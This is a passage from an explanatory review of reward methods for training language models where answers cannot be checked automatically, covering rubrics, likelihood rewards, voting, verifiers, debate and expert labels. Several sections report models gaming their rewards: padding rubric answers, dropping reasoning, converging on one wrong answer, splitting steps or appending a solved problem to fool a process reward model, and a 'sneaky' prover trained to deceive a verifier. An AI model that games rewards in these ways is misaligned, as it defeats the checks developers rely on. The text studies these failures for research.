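The rubrics help explain the difference. Criteria that reward an answer for including something accounted for 90.2% of their weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content accounted for only 8.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. They also met 60.4% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%. Similarly, the models trained on access rules listed more irrelevant features when a check ignored them.

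A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one, according to one set of ratings. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

The panel's preference for the old answers may be somewhat exaggerated, because its instructions made conciseness one of five qualities to rate and told it to mark down long lists containing several errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training set-up only once, and they acknowledge that their evidence links the rubrics' emphasis to the decline but doesn't prove that the emphasis caused it. Training with more weight on avoiding errors would test this directly.

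On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The physicians' criteria for those questions give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, but the model hadn't trained on those criteria, so the small drop doesn't show that a more balanced rubric would solve the problem. Jayalath and colleagues separately subtracted 1 from the reward of any health answer longer than 750 tokens, which limits padding but doesn't make the remaining claims true.

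### Giving part of the rubric to a program

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a rubric into criteria that a program can check and criteria that only a judge can. For the first kind, a language model extracts a value from the answer and a fixed program compares it with the target. In answer A, the model would extract 870, and the program would reject it because the target is 780.

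RLR³, a method for questions about images, withholds the target from the extractor, which might otherwise report 780 whatever the answer contained. It also hides the image from both the extractor and the judge, because a judge that had the image might work out the right answer and credit a response that never gave it. The model judge that did no harm in the access-rule experiments had a similarly narrow task.

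RLR³ also changes how the criteria combine, giving no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion, however many others it meets. Answer B, which recommended more than five times the intended dose, earned 0.37 under the weighted sum but would earn 0 under RLR³.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on each of three collections of image questions, comparing RLR³ with a reward for the final answer alone. Average accuracy over 15 benchmarks was 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2% with RLR³, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% with the final-answer reward. For each method, they reported the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, so all six figures are probably a little high. The comparison shows that the extra criteria helped, but not how much of the gain came from checking them with a program. The team's audits of failed answers provide more direct evidence that program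 checks and hidden targets reduced false positives without making scoring less accurate.

The repair mainly addresses judging errors. A program can compare a dose with a target, but "makes no false claims" has no single value to extract, so the judge still has to assess it. The program also cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

The target can also be wrong. The bicarbonate question gives the patient's base deficit as 40, along with a blood pH of 7.05 and a bicarbonate level of 5. The Van Slyke equation, a standard way to estimate base deficit from those last two values, gives about 23. A careful answer might point out the conflict and calculate about 450 mEq instead of 780. Both a perfect judge and a program would mark that step wrong, because a rubric reward measures agreement with the written criteria, whether or not they are true.

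## Other ways to judge steps without an automatic check

The bicarbonate rubric depended on a doubtful number. The scores from every other substitute for an automatic check also depend on something being right, which may be a reference answer, a majority of judgements, an expert or a result that arrives months later.

### Making a known answer more probable

Many questions in medicine, law or economics have a known good answer, but no program can reliably recognise the same answer in other words. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the comparison. In their method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning *z* for a question *x*. The training program then appends the reference answer *y*\* and calculates how probable the model finds it:

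$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

In the baker problem, the reference answer is 15. Suppose the model would write "15" in 95 of 100 attempts after reasoning that ends "24 − 9 = 15", and in 4 of 100 after reasoning that ends "24 − 9 = 13". VeriFree would assign rewards of 0.95 and 0.04. A right-or-wrong reward would average the same over many attempts, so VeriFree is a less noisy form of outcome supervision. Like the right-or-wrong reward, it doesn't detect mistakes that the model later repairs.

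The formula also gives credit for only one wording of the answer. If a model writes "8/5" half the time and "1.6" the other half, it is always right but scores 0.5. Zhou and colleagues report that a model can still learn from one wording. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subject areas, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% when a separate model checked the answers.

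For an answer of several tokens (fragments of text), VeriFree multiplies their probabilities, so one unlikely token can make the score very low. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages them instead. In the paper's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 increases the product fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.032, but the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. Averaging therefore penalizes synonyms less, but it also penalizes serious mistakes less. Suppose one token in a ten-token answer is a drug dose, and the model gives each of the other nine a probability of 0.9. If it gives the correct dose a probability of only 0.01, the average is still 0.81, compared with 0.90 if it gives the dose 0.9 as well.

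RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and replaces any negative result with zero. The subtraction alone would not change group-relative advantages, because it is the same for every attempt at a question. The cut-off at zero can change them, because it gives the same score to all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely. On seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for training with rule-based answer checks and 49.4% for VeriFree.

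These gains come from short answers. For a 200-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 7 in 10 billion, too small for the model to learn from. Taking the logarithm solves that problem but creates another. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested both the product and its logarithm on written proofs. Perplexity falls as the model assigns higher probability to the reference proofs, so lower is better.

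| Training of a 3B Llama model | Perplexity | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Reward: probability of the reference | 3.62 | 470 |
| Reward: log-probability of the reference | 3.04 | 9 |
| Imitation of the reference, without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

On proofs, the log-probability reward worked only by eliminating the reasoning it was supposed to improve. Before training, longer reasoning tended to make the reference proof less probable, so the model learned to write less reasoning. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues penalised short reasoning, the model kept writing out its reasoning but did worse. They note that an earlier study with about ten times as much training eventually beat imitation on long answers, so more training may overcome the failure. On short mathematical answers, the reasoning recovered its length and the log-probability reward did about as well as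 checking the answer.

Other versions change what the probability measures. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) measures how probable the reference answer becomes after the model's own answer, which gives credit for close paraphrases. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability of the known answer to get finer scores than a right-or-wrong verdict. Both score the whole response. The P2S method scores parts of the reasoning, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). A model that has seen the answer writes several solutions, and P2S keeps the one that makes the answer most probable. It then gives each segment of a new attempt credit for making a later part of that solution easier to predict. P2S therefore judges steps against a model-written solution, so a sound step that follows a different route may earn little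 credit.

If the reference answer is wrong, all these rewards favour reasoning that leads to the error. The best evidence on the damage comes from training that checks the model's answer against the reference instead of using the reference answer's probability, but both methods depend on the reference being right. Earlier studies had found that models learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one dataset were right. After they removed these, training on the remaining answers gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on correct ones, no better than rewarding the answer's format alone.

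Reference answers in real datasets can often be wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and had to correct 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set.

### Keywords from a reference text

Open-ended writing may have a good example but no single answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, turn the example into a list of keywords. A language model picks out the key points of a reference response and a few short keywords for each. During training, a program finds the longest sequence of keywords that the new response and the reference share in the same order. For each key point, the score is

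$$\frac{\text{length of the shared sequence}}{\text{length of the longer keyword list}}$$

and the content reward is the average over the key points. The other half of the reward comes from small programs that check style, such as length and formatting.

Despite the name "reward chain", the method scores only the finished response, not each reasoning step. A response can also have the keywords in the right order and still be wrong. Suppose the reference on acidosis gives the keywords "base deficit", "780", "150" and "slowly". The response "From the base deficit, give all 780 mEq at once, because 150 given slowly is too little" would score 1 because it contains all four in order, although it recommends the dangerous dose.

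Such contradictions are probably rare in ordinary instructions, where the method did well. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 31.1 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 28.8 for a learned reward model, 28.3 for rubrics and 27.5 for RLPR. The method also beat imitation of ten times as many examples by 0.6 points for this model and 1.3 for a larger one, which is less than Jiang and colleagues' phrase "substantially outperforms" suggests. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, so a factual error in its answer becomes part of the target. Using three references for each question makes the reward less sensitive to wording, but doesn't help if all three contain the same error.

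### Agreement among repeated judgements

A developer with no reference answer can ask a model to judge the same step many times and take the majority verdict. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen3-32B judge every step of about 64,000 mathematical solutions 16 times, then trained a smaller model on the majority verdicts.

Voting works well against independent mistakes. If each reading of a step is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of 15 readings is wrong only 5% of the time. (An odd number avoids ties.) But voting can't remove a mistake that most readings share. If a solution set has 100 steps, and a misconception makes the judge wrong nine times out of ten on ten of them, the majority of 15 readings will almost certainly be wrong on all ten.

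| Steps | Errors from one reading | Errors after 15 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 with independent mistakes | 27 | 4.5 |
| 10 with a shared misconception | 9 | 10 |
| All 100 | 36 | 14.5 |

The total number of errors falls by more than half, but shared errors become slightly more common and make up over two-thirds of those that remain. The shared errors also look the most trustworthy, because the votes on them are nearly unanimous.

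In the experiment, the independent mistakes seem to have mattered more. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with the majority on 89% of steps and with a single reading on 76%. On ProcessBench, whose score combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions, a PRM trained on majority labels scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 for single readings and 66.4 when the labelling model could see the correct final answer. Seeing the answer may have lowered the score because the labelling model tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly.

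The labels also helped in reinforcement learning. A PRM that explained its verdicts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for rewarding correct answers. About two-thirds of that difference comes from three small competition sets, where a few problems can change the score by several points. A PRM trained on the same labels without explanations reached 44.1%, so voting alone gave almost no advantage over rewarding correct answers.

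Using agreement directly as the reward failed. Rahman and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the most common answer among its own 16 attempts. Accuracy rose at first, but after 150 training steps it collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports that majority-vote rewards jumped but performance later fell. The trained PRM avoided this because its labels came from a fixed model, so the model in training couldn't make its own mistakes the majority answer.

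The model being trained could still exploit the process reward model (PRM). When part of the reward was the share of steps marked right, the model raised that share by splitting simple operations into many small steps. In another version, it put its whole solution into a single step, and without strict format rules it appended a different problem that it had already solved, which the PRM then marked instead. The most successful use of the step labels gave no credit to wrong steps in accepted solutions and no blame to right steps in rejected ones. It averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when the reward depended only on the PRM's final verdict.

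### A critic that is itself checked

A written criticism contains more information than a vote, but a model can invent the criticism. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this problem while training a model to grade mathematical proofs written in prose. Experts gave each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it had a fatal error. The *verifier*, here a language model rather than a formal tool, wrote a list of problems and a score *s*′. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the experts' score.

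Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its sixth step divides by zero. A verifier rewarded only for matching the correct score gets full reward for giving 0, even if it cites a nonexistent error in the second step. Training it this way would teach it to recognise bad proofs without identifying their errors. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts mark the criticisms as well, and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those marks. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark removes the credit for the nonexistent error. The average mark for criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs, but these marks came from the same meta-verifier that the verifier had been trained to score well with.

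The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs and assesses them. Besides format rules, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the model's score for its own proof, and *m* is the mark for its self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0 if it claims the proof is perfect and up to 0.24 if it admits the fatal error. This rewards honesty as long as the verifier finds the error. If the verifier misses it and gives the proof 1, the model gets up to 1 for claiming perfection and only 0.76 for admitting the truth.

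To reduce such misses, the system reads each proof many times. If one reading has a 10% chance of finding an error, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is 0.9<sup>64</sup>, or about 0.1%. Repeated readings don't help if the verifier never finds the error because it doesn't understand the relevant mathematics. In the last two rounds of training, repeated readings filtered by the meta-verifier replaced all human labels. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks agreed well with experts but give no figure.

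Experts judged that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 readings. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaw in its own proof.

### Prose proofs at research level

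Research problems are harder to mark than contest problems, which have known solutions and are short enough for an expert to mark in a sitting. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by working mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but that experts had rejected another it had been confident about. In the organisers' own trial, according to The Sociable, leading public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts accepted only two.

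The October release was much larger. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI said that results without them could contain errors.

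Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two that depended on it. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the share with problems could be higher, since nobody could have read hundreds of research papers in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones.

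Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it. If OpenAI's account is right, the audit caught an error after publication that earlier checks had missed.

A prose proof also has to be readable before anyone can judge its steps, whereas a Lean proof can establish a theorem that nobody understands. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

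### Debate and prover-verifier games

Debate is meant to make difficult reasoning easier to judge by having a second model attack it. Two models defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the winner. In the bicarbonate case, one model might recommend giving all 780 mEq at once. Its opponent needs to find only one weak point, such as the claim that rapid correction is harmless, and the judge can then assess that claim instead of the whole treatment. The method depends on false statements being easier to refute than to defend.

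Debate relies on the judge's ability to recognise the better argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters, but not the judges, read a story. Model judges answered 76% of questions about it correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. The debaters could support their claims with quotations from the story, which gave the judges solid evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judging a reasoning step is often closer to this second case, because the judge can read everything but may not understand it. And if both debaters believe that 40 is a plausible base deficit, neither will challenge it.

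A *prover-verifier game* trains the judge as well. In the version Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, a small verifier learns to tell right solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. A "helpful" prover earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it. Each round of sneaky solutions gives the verifier new mistakes to learn from. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's.

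This protects against persuasive errors better than a fixed judge does, but the game requires labels showing which solutions are right. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key. In medicine or law, an expert would have to label the solutions, and an expert who accepts a persuasive error would train the verifier to accept it too.

### Experts and later results

Experts could label the steps directly, as people did for PRM800K. At one minute per step, physicians would need over 13,000 hours to produce a medical dataset of the same size (800,000 labels), and real cases would often take longer. For the second round of First Proof, the organisers paid experts to spend two days together reviewing proofs. Scientific American says such reviews normally take half a year or more. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said in the magazine's article *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle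 to foretell their own future* that checking the first round had shown how hard it can be to tell whether the results are correct. Models make mistakes that no expert would, so reviewers can't rely on their usual sense of where to look.

Because expert labels are expensive, developers often use a few to train or test a model that supplies the rest. DeepSeekMath-V2 did this with whole proofs. The experts' mistakes can then carry over into the labels the model produces.

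Disagreement between experts also limits how precise the labels can be. Suppose two experts are each right about 90% of steps and make independent mistakes. They will agree on 82% of steps, and on every step of a ten-step solution about 14% of the time. A third opinion can settle many of these differences. But experts who learned from the same outdated guideline may agree completely and still be wrong, and so may repeated readings by one model.

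Real outcomes can be used to judge a model's work without relying on anyone's opinion. A laboratory can test a catalyst the model proposes, and doctors can see whether a patient recovers after a treatment it recommends. But a single result may arrive weeks later, after dozens of steps, and it doesn't show which step was responsible. An experiment can also fail because a sample was contaminated, and a patient may recover despite poor advice.

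Chance affects such outcomes, so collecting useful labels from them takes many cases and a long time. If 80% of patients recover after good advice and 70% after poor advice, a trial would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers also can't ethically give patients dangerous doses so that a model can learn from the results. In law, a ruling may take years, and it shows what one court decided rather than whether every step of the argument was sound. Delayed outcomes are therefore more useful for testing a model that judges reasoning than for training one step by step.

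### Whether step judgement transfers

An option that takes fewer resources is to train a step judge on problems that have automatic checks and use it on problems that don't. The best evidence for this is FoVer, which trained PRMs on formal problems and improved their performance on several kinds of problems in ordinary English. But the gains were uneven, and some earlier PRMs did worse than an untrained model on such problems.

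Reasoning skill can also carry over from other subjects to mathematics. Yu and colleagues left mathematics questions out of RLPR's training data, but the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, still rose from 63.0% to 78.0%. Part of such a gain may come from learning to present answers properly, since Zhu and Kang saw scores rise when they rewarded format alone. The result also doesn't show that the model became better at judging steps, because RLPR does not involve judging them.

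Evidence from one subject is a poor guide to another, even when both have answer keys. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a Qwen model tolerated wrong reference answers for up to 70% of its training questions in mathematics and science, but on graph problems it did worse when 50% were wrong. Rahman and colleagues suggest that ScalePRM could extend to open-ended subjects because it needs no answer key, but they tested it only on mathematics. The labelling model was already good at mathematics, and voting can't supply any knowledge of law that the model lacks.

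All the favourable transfer results come from tasks with known answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise have measured them. FoVer's informal problems had answer keys but no formal check on each step. The results therefore support using a trained judge on similar problems whose answers are unknown. They are much weaker evidence for using one on a treatment plan or a legal brief, where people disagree about what a good step is.

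Developers can still look for a judge's errors in a domain without automatic checks. One method is to plant errors in documents that experts have approved, for example by changing a first dose from 150 mEq to 780 mEq, and see whether the judge rejects the altered step. This tests only for errors that somebody thought to plant. Another method is to have experts assess a random sample of the steps without seeing the judge's verdicts. Zhu and Kang used this method on a model that compared answers and found no mistakes in 100 samples, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

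The sample has to come from the model's output after training against the judge, because older answers can make a weak judge look safer than it is, as they did for Mahmoud and colleagues. Where outcomes eventually become known, a developer can also record the judge's verdicts in advance and compare them with the outcomes. If steps that the judge approved lead to good results no more often than steps it rejected, its training on mathematics hasn't carried over.
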